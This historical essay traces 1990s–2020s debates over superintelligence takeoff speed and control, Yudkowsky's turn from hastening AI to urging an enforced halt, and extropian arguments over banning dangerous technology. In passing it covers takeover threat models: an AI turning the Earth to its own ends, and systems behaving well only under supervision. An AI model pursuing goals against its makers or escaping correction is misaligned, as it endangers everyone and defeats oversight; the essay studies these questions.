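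He thought some people who expected an explosion were picturing a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter and finds each step equally hard. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but at a steady rate. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades, but chips had also become harder to design, so they had not improved any faster.

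He made a similar argument about economic growth. If thinking becomes cheaper, so do the things that require it, and the world's output jumps once, but the growth rate afterwards need not change. On the list, he added that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. He therefore saw no simple relation between processor speed and the speed of progress.

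Hanson also expected large changes. He expected uploaded people to appear within the next century, and thought they might bring spurts of growth as people made the easy improvements to them.

More had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned the step from there to superintelligence. He pointed out that human scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not worked out how to make minds smarter. He added that a very fast AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

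Max More also thought that the world would change slowly even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money, and it would have to work with people, companies and slower machines. Businesses used computers for decades before economists saw a clear effect on productivity, because companies had to reorganize to benefit.

The evidence for these objections came from economies in which people did all the research. It is good evidence that faster tools alone are not enough for a sudden takeoff, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace the researchers, the case Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind.

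Hal Finney suggested on the list that computers might have had little effect so far because there was still too little computing power. If total computing power overtook total human brainpower in a few decades, and programs became as good as people at solving problems, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow a millionfold. Laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could use them. Hanson answered that society had always had more ideas than it could put into practice. He added that even if the economy came to grow as fast as computing power, it would double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

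Nick Bostrom, by contrast, thought very rapid change was possible. He expected either superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology to lead to the other fairly soon, and guessed that with adequate hardware the software might take only a few years. But he rejected Vinge's claim that nobody could know what would follow. He thought a superintelligence would probably keep the values its makers gave it, so people could predict a good deal from those values and might be able to choose them well. He wrote that it could end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, though he later took the risk of unintended values much more seriously.

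Yudkowsky took the most extreme position. He thought that a "seed AI", his term for a first AI able to redesign itself to be more intelligent, might start with far less than human ability, and that the final runaway could take a fraction of a second. He told the list that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project the size of the one that built the atomic bomb, he could probably create a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. This did not alarm him, because at the time he believed a superintelligence would be ethical.

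Vinge was less certain of a sudden takeoff than Yudkowsky or his own paper suggested. In a message of 16 September, he wrote that a very hard takeoff was most likely, with the intelligence spread across networks of many small processors. He thought the next most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large software systems. He told More that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. His worst case, which he wrote "might be a real extinction event," was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two countries taking greater and greater risks to be first.

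Hanson found the result disappointing. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them, and Hanson gave up trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's argument.

### From speed to location

Two points from 1998 became central to the later dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson thought that progress in AI required many small insights, built up over years of reading and experience, while Yudkowsky expected most of it to come from a few big discoveries. A single project was therefore unlikely to have all the necessary insights if Hanson was right, but might find them before anyone else if Yudkowsky was.

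Anders Sandberg had also argued in his comment that one group was unlikely to get far ahead of everybody else, because a small group would lack the specialists it needed and competitors would be working on early versions of the same technology. He noted that the United States had built the first nuclear weapons but could not stop other countries from building their own.

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They discussed an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims to have improved its own tools so much that it can now "take over the world". Hanson used the phrase to mean that its costs would be low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answered that it would need something as important as the invention of animal or human brains.

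Yudkowsky thought ordinary companies failed this test because their improvements did not feed back strongly enough. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared these companies to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest, so his income rises once and then stays the same. To get exponential growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest.

He proposed testing for strong feedback by suddenly improving the technology and seeing how much faster the next improvements arrive. He guessed that if the chipmaker Intel received computers from ten years in the future, its engineers might double the number of transistors on a chip in 17 months instead of 18. But if the engineers were uploads running on Intel's chips, a 64-fold increase in chip speed would make them work 64 times faster.

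Yudkowsky then rewrote the 1996 calculation as an equation. Let *y* be the time that the researchers experience and *t* the time on the calendar. If chip speed grows as eʸ and the researchers run at chip speed, then dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity when *t* reaches the constant *C*. If progress on chips stalled while the researchers were running at 64 times human speed, they could live through ten years of delay in about eight calendar weeks. Yudkowsky also allowed for delays caused by slow machinery, in which case the speed of the machinery would set the pace.

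Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and less interesting than a machine that became smarter. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. Hanson had written something similar in 1996, and the equation does not answer his objection. But Yudkowsky had made the disagreement clearer. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the main issue as the returns on reinvesting intelligence, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

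The two views had different implications for safety. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one machine improves itself so quickly that nobody can compete with it or stop it. Its goals may then decide the whole future, so its makers must get them right before switching it on. In Hanson's scenario, many companies improve their machines at similar rates and trade with one another. A badly designed AI could still do serious damage, but its competitors, the courts and the police would have roughly comparable machines, and people could learn from early failures. Hanson's work on uploading suggested a different danger, that cheap copies of human minds would drive wages down to little more than the cost of running a copy.

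However, the speed of a takeoff and its location are separate questions. Change might spread across the whole economy and still come too quickly for governments to manage, or a single project might pull ahead over several years, slowly enough for others to notice. Yudkowsky's fears depend most on a takeoff that is both sudden and confined to one place.

### What would count as evidence

In 1998 and 2008, nobody had an AI that could do much research, so both sides had to argue from analogies and simple models. AI that helps develop its own successors allows a more direct test of their claims.

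In 1998, Hanson pointed out that better computers did not make chips improve faster, and More saw no reason why AI researchers should do better than human ones. This part of their case would be weaker if each improvement in AI made the next one arrive much sooner.

But a single speed-up would not show that a hard takeoff had begun, because progress might then continue steadily at the new rate. In Yudkowsky's calculation, the rate has to keep doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, and it would take a series of measurements to show that.

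More's practical obstacles need a separate test, because an AI might improve quickly at research long before companies reorganized to use it, and chip factories and the wider economy might hardly speed up.

Someone would have to compare several developers over time to learn whether one project could leave the others behind. Hanson's expectation of a shared takeoff depends on useful knowledge spreading between developers, so it would look weaker if the leaders kept their methods secret.

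## How did Eliezer Yudkowsky go from hastening superintelligence to opposing it?

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky urged the Extropians list to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, but in March 2023 he urged governments to stop anyone from building it, by force if necessary. Throughout, he expected a superintelligence to have the power to decide humanity's future, but he changed his mind about what its goals would be. At first he thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He gave up this belief in stages between 2000 and about 2002. For at least ten years after that he still wanted to build a superintelligence, as long as it was safe, so his call for a halt came long after he began to fear AI.

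### The interim meaning of life

In a message headed *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky, then 17, told the list about two web pages he had just published. One was "Staring into the Singularity", the essay with the four-year calculation. It included what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It was interim because he did not know the real meaning of life and expected a smarter mind to find it.

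Tim Freeman, who read the list only occasionally, wrote to him three days later, and Yudkowsky forwarded their exchange to the list as *Interim purpose* (1996). Freeman agreed that the Singularity mattered enormously, but he wanted to maximize the probability of reaching it, even if that took longer. He thought the suffering in the meantime was small compared with the loss if it never came. He thought there was a good chance the Singularity would not happen by 2035, and recommended that people look after their health so they could wait for it.

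Yudkowsky saw no conflict between the two goals. "The minimum-time path to the Singularity is the maximum-probability path," he wrote. He thought that if it did not happen by 2035, it never would, because civilization would not last long enough.

A simple model shows what he was assuming. Suppose each year brings a chance *r* of a disaster that ends civilization, and a Singularity after *t* years of preparation has a chance *q*(*t*) of going well. The chance of success is then (1 − *r*)ᵗ × *q*(*t*). If *q* is always 1, every year of delay lowers the odds and Yudkowsky was right. But if *r* is 1 per cent and 20 years of preparation would raise *q* from 50 to 90 per cent, waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to about 74 per cent.

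Yudkowsky did treat *q* as practically 1. Freeman worried that people revived from cryonic storage might be no more than pets. Yudkowsky answered that the "Powers", his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, and that he was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow". Freeman replied that his fear was of having nothing left to contribute, not of evil.

### Why the Powers would be ethical

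On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky explained his confidence after another member had compared it to faith. He started from the idea that a mind acts on goals, most of which serve some further goal. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. An intelligent mind benefits from checking these links, since there is no reason to cross the room if a tissue is already at hand.

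Yudkowsky wrote that in people the chain usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there, with no justification of its own. A mind that questioned all its goals would look further, for a goal that justified itself, much as philosophers have looked for an uncaused first cause. He called such a goal the Meaning of Life and thought it would be the same for every mind. A Power that had not yet found it would make finding it an interim goal, as he had.

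He concluded from this that programmers should not give an AI fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, because such rules could backfire badly. He also concluded that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it. If human lives had none, he wrote, then ethically speaking "I don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms". He added that he did believe they had such meaning, partly for reasons he had not published.

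Yudkowsky noticed a gap in the argument and passed over it. He wrote that the Power would be ethical "depending on" whether the meaning it discovered could override its built-in goals, but he gave no reason to think it could.

Later that month he made fun of people who feared superintelligent machines. In *SI* (1996), he replied to a member who had joked that an AI with an IQ of 1,600 would need great patience not to start Armageddon, given how annoying people are. Yudkowsky compared this to describing heaven by the length of its walls. He was right that a machine need not share human irritations, and he kept making that point after he became afraid of AI, but such a machine may also lack human kindness.

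By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008. According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, it used expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so building a superintelligence makes no difference. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning. Then:

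value of building − value of not building = *p* × (difference if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

Only the first term matters, so people should act as if life had meaning. Since they had failed to discover that meaning, they should build something smart enough to discover it.

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought this argument had more flaws than he could count. The most serious is that it assumes either some moral truth compels every possible mind or nothing matters at all. It gives no weight to a third case, in which people care a great deal about staying alive but no argument can make a machine care too. Building a superintelligence could then be a catastrophe.

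### Cultishness and passivity

Other extropians objected first to Yudkowsky's tone and later to his logic. In December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", one member wrote that the Singularity had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky later credited the remark to Anders Sandberg, though only from memory.

Yudkowsky replied angrily that he was working harder than his critics. He divided problems into those people had to solve before the Singularity, such as raising human intelligence, and those they could leave until afterwards, when smarter minds would "solve it in seconds". His second group included whether the Powers would be ethical and whether the Singularity was a good thing. He wrote that people needed only short answers to these questions for now, and his were "of course" and "almost certainly".

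Eight months later he conceded part of the point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997). A professor who was breeding more efficient chickens had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and wondered whether to retire because his work would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by arguing that better chickens would feed people who might help bring the Singularity about. Yudkowsky admitted that the idea could lead to passivity, but not that it was cultish, and asked the list how to present it better. He did not apply the warning about passivity to himself, although he was leaving the most important question about superintelligence for the superintelligence to answer.

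### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom put the central objection to him on the list in December 1998. He doubted that superintelligence implied morality, because some very intelligent people are wicked. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but wrote that it might not be motivated to act on that knowledge, so its makers should build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival.

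Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong values, or values that conflicted. He also asked Bostrom to define "human", because a machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He thought that small errors in the original values could grow as the machine improved itself, and he put the chance that built-in constraints would make the difference between extermination and paradise at about 1 per cent. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead, and thought it would be immoral to ensure that it was kind to humans.

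Yudkowsky's warnings about badly specified values were good, and he repeated many of them later. In 1998 he saw the difficulty of writing down human values as a reason to let a superintelligent machine find its own, but after 2002 he saw that difficulty as a reason not to turn the machine on.

In March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote to Lee Daniel Crocker that with enough superintelligence they would both reach the same truth, whatever they had believed at the start. But he had a small doubt, and said that even advanced Powers might depend on how they began. He was more worried that an early, half-finished transhuman would run amok.

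### A plan to beat nanotechnology

By then Yudkowsky had another reason to hurry. In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of the 2008 posts, he recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with nanotechnology. Some fellow technophiles proposed impregnable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the debate he had noticed "for the first time" that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. So he decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology.

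The list suggests that he misremembered the date, or had once mentioned the danger without grasping it. In the "Singularity-worship" thread, he had already written that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into "gray goo", runaway machines that consume everything to copy themselves. At the time, he wanted to raise human intelligence first because he doubted an ordinary person could design an AI.

Yudkowsky set out the new strategy in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). The goal was to create at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. He considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and AI the best way to prevent that. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005.

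The work would begin with free, open-source software for building AI programs. Programmers would first use it to find errors and write code more cheaply, so companies would adopt it, and an industry would grow up around it and improve it. Software that understood source code could eventually improve its own. A non-profit would pay for the last stage, which would run on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky also wanted to work against any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if that failed. He thought the project should store copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. Under a complete ban, its programmers might have to work anonymously and encrypt their messages to each other. He hoped that politicians would leave the project alone and that the subject would stay off television.

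The plan made sense only if whatever AI it produced would be good. Yudkowsky considered nanotechnological war, bans and hostile publicity in detail, and he thought the finished machine could decide for itself what to do next.

In July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute later became known for warning about superintelligence, but it began as an attempt to build one. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that the institute had dropped the open-source approach and intended to have a private team design a seed AI in three stages.

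### Friendly AI as a fallback

The change began that year with a problem that seemed minor to Yudkowsky. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalled thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Their preference would carry no weight in that case under his own theory, but it gave them a reason to support a rival project that would respect it, and he hated the idea of people fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die. It seemed dishonest to him to take Atkins's money without providing for that preference.

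So Yudkowsky began to design a backup morality for the machine to use only if it found no objective one. Until then he had relied on the machine to discover morality, but designing a backup forced him to ask how a programmer would put any morality into a machine.

He published the result as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a text of nearly book length. He defined Friendly AI as getting AI systems that make real-world plans, including systems far more intelligent than humans, to act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. He wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". The design could not depend on keeping the machine ignorant or weak, because it might not stay that way.

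In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine turns the whole solar system into computer parts to help with the calculation, killing everyone. Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about such cases. He argued that people can see at once that this would be unfriendly, so a machine that fully understood how they make such judgments could see it too. Ideally, it would act well even if all its programmers had the wrong idea of friendliness.

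Eric Drexler and Ben Goertzel praised the work. It did not lead Yudkowsky to recommend slowing down. In the table of contents, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (deciding not to develop a technology) and a plus sign beside "selective support".

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky criticised himself harshly for this. He recalled treating Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having a fallback let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, then 20 per cent, without reconsidering the whole plan. He had discovered that AI could be dangerous, but he still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. The 2001 text is more serious than this account suggests, since it describes failure as a threat to everyone.

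### The change of 2002

Yudkowsky dated the real break to the moment he understood what he called an optimization process. He defined it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* as something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". The idea came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forces a certain outcome without thinking. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection produce unlikely results. With this third example, he saw what all three had in common, which did not include understanding what is good.

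A standard formula from decision theory makes the point clearer. A machine that steers the future can choose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the machine's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to that outcome, and U(*o*) is how highly it rates the outcome. Greater intelligence improves the estimates in P. It does nothing to U, and a programmer could put in any U at all. Someone who filled it with paperclips would get a machine that was extremely good at making paperclips.

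This answers Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. A mind that questions all its goals can judge them only by the goals it already has. A paperclip machine that examined its goal of making paperclips would find that keeping the goal leads to more paperclips. Intelligence does not by itself produce good goals, and his earlier plans had depended on the belief that it does.

He then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. One might expect this from a machine told to pursue an unknown ultimate purpose, since it would gather whatever is useful for any purpose and would keep doing so if it never found its own.

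Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the posts, puts the last stage in 2003. He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He also found his old writing too painful to reread. The list messages are therefore better evidence for what he believed in the 1990s, and they show that, as he later said, he thought superintelligence would be ethical and wanted it as soon as possible.

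Four years earlier, Bostrom had already made the decisive argument, that knowing what is good is different from wanting to do it. In another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky recalled that when someone once raised this objection, it seemed to him "mere denial".

Yudkowsky described the emotional side of the change as learning that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had thought of the future as indestructible, much as some teenagers think of themselves. He had good arguments for taking risks, but they would make no difference if the machine he built had the wrong goals. He decided to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI.

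He still expected a sudden takeoff and still thought the first superintelligence might determine the whole future. These beliefs had made him impatient in the 1990s, but they became reasons for fear once he stopped trusting the machine's goals.

### Still trying to build it

Yudkowsky did not yet oppose superintelligence in 2004, when *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that. He now based the standard on human wishes and no longer expected a machine to find one that would bind every possible mind. He also wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than artificial intelligence.

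In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pointed out a difficulty with this programme. He thought Yudkowsky would overlook important things if he tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness could not be added later as a separate part: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He thought researchers had to forget their rivals to see how hard the problem was.

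Both men had a point. If safety has to shape the whole design, a project that ignores it is useless however quickly it finishes. But Yudkowsky's reply gave no reason to think the careful project would finish first, and on his own view the right design would not help if someone else had already built the wrong one. Either his side had to be much faster than everyone else, or somebody had to stop the others.

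For years he relied on being faster. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), he was still describing how a good superintelligence might set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked him and his colleagues about their plans. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

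### The call for a halt

By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop others from building superintelligence. On 29 March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He thought that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like the conditions of the time, everyone on Earth would probably die.

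In his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that companies use to train AI. He wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods became more efficient, and make no exceptions for governments or armies. He said the countries that agreed should track every advanced chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a cluster. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

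Yudkowsky had planned in 1999 to escape a ban by moving abroad, but in 2023 he wanted an international agreement to prevent anyone from doing that. Whether such an agreement could work is a separate question from whether AI is as dangerous as he believes. In the 1990s he had argued that technology was too powerful for anyone to stop.

He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, but they do not design its goals, and nobody can read those goals from the numbers. A superintelligence made this way would probably want something strange that its makers never intended. It could kill people without hating them, by using the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends. People would lose any conflict with it and would not get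 a second try. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence.

Critics had answered much of this argument before the book came out. The economist Bryan Caplan went through an earlier version premise by premise and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). So even a sceptic could accept the point Yudkowsky had got wrong in 1996, and the dispute is mostly about how much follows from it.

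Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, thought that Yudkowsky's institute claimed far too much. In an essay on what he called its "Scary Idea", he accepted that advanced AI carried risks, perhaps even a risk of extinction. But he had found no clear argument that an AI without a proof of friendliness would almost certainly be disastrous, so he put one together himself. In his version, such an AI would probably have a hard takeoff, which would then probably end badly. Each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely. If the two steps are each 80 per cent likely, the chance of disaster by this route is 64 per cent, which is alarming but well short of the certainty in the book's title.

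The two steps also need separate support. Robin Hanson's objections to a sudden takeoff apply to the first. The second depends on how far training misses its target. Companies train AI on human writing and reward it for behaving well, so its goals are not picked at random from everything a mind could want. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence of what a system will do once nobody can correct it. That is a strong reason to distrust the system, but it does not show that its goals will be lethal.

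Other critics point to his record. A commenter called Cormac asked him in 2008 how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current views. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject more than anyone else. He later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more fully.

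Yudkowsky's messages from the 1990s partly support Garfinkel's criticism. He was more certain of the Powers' ethics than that the sun would rise, and he thought a seed AI might be possible by 2005. This is a good reason not to accept his probabilities on trust, but it gives much less reason to feel safe, since his worst mistake was to assume that a superintelligence would turn out well.

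## Did extropians think dangerous technologies should be restrained?

Extropians disagreed about whether dangerous technologies should be restrained. Max More thought that attempts to give them up would fail and lead to deaths, and he later generalized this view into the proactionary principle. Eugen Leitl wanted to outlaw some AI research, and said he would bomb anyone about to build a superhuman AI despite a ban. Yudkowsky told Leitl in 2000 to trust the engineers, but since 2023 has supported a policy close to Leitl's.

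### Bill Joy's proposal

The public argument began in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species (Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*).

Joy saw only one realistic response, which he called relinquishment. He wanted people "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. According to a press report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, he cited the US government's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He thought verifying relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

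More replied on 7 May in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued first that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He also thought that if only the careful countries held back, the technology would pass to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up instead, so that they would have defences first.

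More did accept some narrow restrictions. He mentioned Drexler's proposal for nanomachines that stop working unless someone feeds them a rare ingredient. But he expected less careful developers to ignore even these restrictions.

The history of biological weapons partly supports both men. The United States ended its programme in 1969, which shows that a powerful country can give up a weapon. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons and secretly ran a huge programme anyway.

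More's other argument was the moral one that Joy's policy would leave billions of people to suffer from diseases that new technology might cure. He wrote that he too worried about extinction, and saw it happening every day as people aged and died, one at a time. He called this the "serial extinction of humanity". He also wrote that he found "mere survival" inadequate, so relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of surviving.

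This last step is the weakest part of the essay. People can reasonably risk their own lives for knowledge or adventure, and the Extropian Principles left such choices to each person, but a technology that might kill everyone also endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

More conceded that people needed to think more about runaway superintelligent AI. He suggested that it had received less attention than nanotechnology because AI seemed further away with every step forward. To avoid a conflict between people and machines, he wanted people to absorb computers into their bodies and businesses as quickly as they could.

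The Extropy Institute then made opposing Joy and other critics part of its programme. Its 2001 conference was part of a planned "cultural counter-offensive", according to the introduction in Humanity+'s *Remembering Conferences on high-tech, bio-tech, and other heady things*. Natasha Vita-More introduced a Progress Action Coalition there. But the organisers acknowledged dangers from AI and nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was one of the sponsors.

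### Leitl and the laboratories

On 29 September 2000, when members of the list were discussing why an AI would want to be friendly, Leitl said he thought it would not. "If it's friendly, it's less than useful," he wrote. He expected powerful AI to come from evolution, with programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for limited resources. Such a process favours the programs that spread best. He asked "Do you work for rabbits?" to make the point that people would have nothing to offer those programs.

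He wanted governments to regulate research on programs that evolve their own code, and to enforce the rules more strictly as computers improved. He wanted them to outlaw projects that spread such work across home computers, and to confine the rest to secure laboratories with no outside connection. He proposed similar rules for research on engineered germs and self-copying nanomachines, which he preferred to see done in space. He doubted that these measures would be enough, but thought they would be "buying precious time". He said that if someone was about to build a superhuman AI despite a worldwide moratorium, he would "nuke him without a second thought".

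A member who signed as CYMM answered that nobody had used such force even against drug producers in the Andes, and that it would be harder still to stop 20,000 students working in their dormitories. Leitl agreed that some people would always get through but thought severe penalties would deter others. He repeated that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat was convincing, and that this should be standard procedure for dangers on that scale. He wrote that he disliked where the logic was leading and that there had to be "a more constructive way out".

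Yudkowsky (2000) replied the same day in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asking whether Leitl was so much smarter than the people who had managed to build the AI. He thought voting and laws made sense for social life, where the same situations recur, but he considered creating the first superintelligence an engineering problem that one group would face once. He argued that the best solution was "to trust the engineer who makes it", because politics and force would only lower the chance of a good outcome.

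Yudkowsky sent a correction less than an hour later. He wrote that good intentions also required competence, and that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about trusting the competence of whoever came first. But he saw no alternative, and added, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope."

When people can make a decision only once, nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, which is a reason to require more checks beforehand rather than rely on trust. Knowing how to make a machine intelligent also doesn't prove that someone can make it safe, as Yudkowsky himself later insisted.

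Leitl defended his position by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers would be dead, but if they were wrong, the dead would fill planets across millions of light years. Yudkowsky answered that if Leitl was wrong, the whole planet might also be lost to grey goo. Leitl said his rule covered grey goo developers too. He thought they had several decades before any of these technologies arrived, and wanted the list to use the time to look for solutions.

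Hal Finney listed four things that would have to happen for AI to wipe out humanity: the evolutionary method would have to produce an AI, and the AI would have to keep improving without getting stuck, want to wipe out humans, and succeed. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the total risk would be about 6 per cent, which is still an enormous risk to take with everyone's life. Finney also questioned whether it would be bad for a superintelligence to replace humanity, which he thought was different from destruction by mindless goo.

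Samantha Atkins, another member, objected to Leitl's fear. She wanted people to find a positive way to guide a technology that was coming anyway, and thought his attitude was more poisonous than what he feared.

### Twenty per cent or sixty

The two men resumed their quarrel in April 2001. Leitl wrote that even a small but real chance of catastrophe made building such an AI "a monumentally bad idea". He thought Joy was right, though he wanted a delay more than a permanent renunciation: "just hold the horses until we're ready".

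Yudkowsky replied with some made-up numbers. Suppose that an attempt to avoid all risk has a 1 per cent chance of working completely. If it fails, less responsible people develop the technology in secret and the risk of extinction is 60 per cent. The total risk is then

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

Yudkowsky thought that accepting a 20 per cent risk from the start would be much safer, and that Joy missed this because he treated every possible extinction as equally intolerable, however likely it was. Yudkowsky's plan to build AI before nanotechnology followed the same reasoning and was close to what Nick Bostrom called differential technological development.

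The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the numbers. With these risks, attempting a ban is better if it has more than a two-thirds chance of working. If careful development and a failed ban both carried a 95 per cent risk, instead of 20 per cent for careful development, attempting a ban would be better even with a 1 per cent chance of success. By 2023 Yudkowsky thought that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so the same method could lead him to the opposite policy.

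The science fiction writer Damien Broderick asked Leitl what being "ready" would mean. On 1 May, Leitl answered that people would be less vulnerable once they had uploaded, because they could then keep up with the machines and eventually become indistinguishable from them. But he expected AI to arrive first, because an AI can evolve to fit its hardware, while an upload has to imitate a brain not designed to run on a computer.

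Leitl saw problems with his own proposal to escape the danger by uploading people. Those who refused would probably die as the uploads transformed the world, and he wasn't sure whether to respect their choice or upload them anyway. The first uploads might also lose patience and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2000 that the molecular computers Leitl wanted for uploading could run a dangerous AI too. Leitl fairly compared them to genetic engineering, which produces both medicines and weapons.

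### Burden-of-proof tennis

By June 2002, Leitl was calling for a ban on research into self-improving AI. He said he would not trust Yudkowsky, or anyone else "who goes on two legs", to build one. He considered enforcement a separate question and put it off.

Yudkowsky called enforcement "the crux of the entire issue". If a vote could get rid of AI, he asked, why not vote to ban every existential risk? He thought attempts to slow research would affect universities and non-profits before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states, so the most dangerous developers would gain on everyone else.

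This is a strong argument against a ban that only scrupulous people obey, but a weaker one against a ban that governments can enforce. To enforce a ban, governments would need something they can monitor. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought a team might build an AI on ordinary computers, but in his 2023 proposal governments would monitor the large clusters of specialised chips that companies now use for training.

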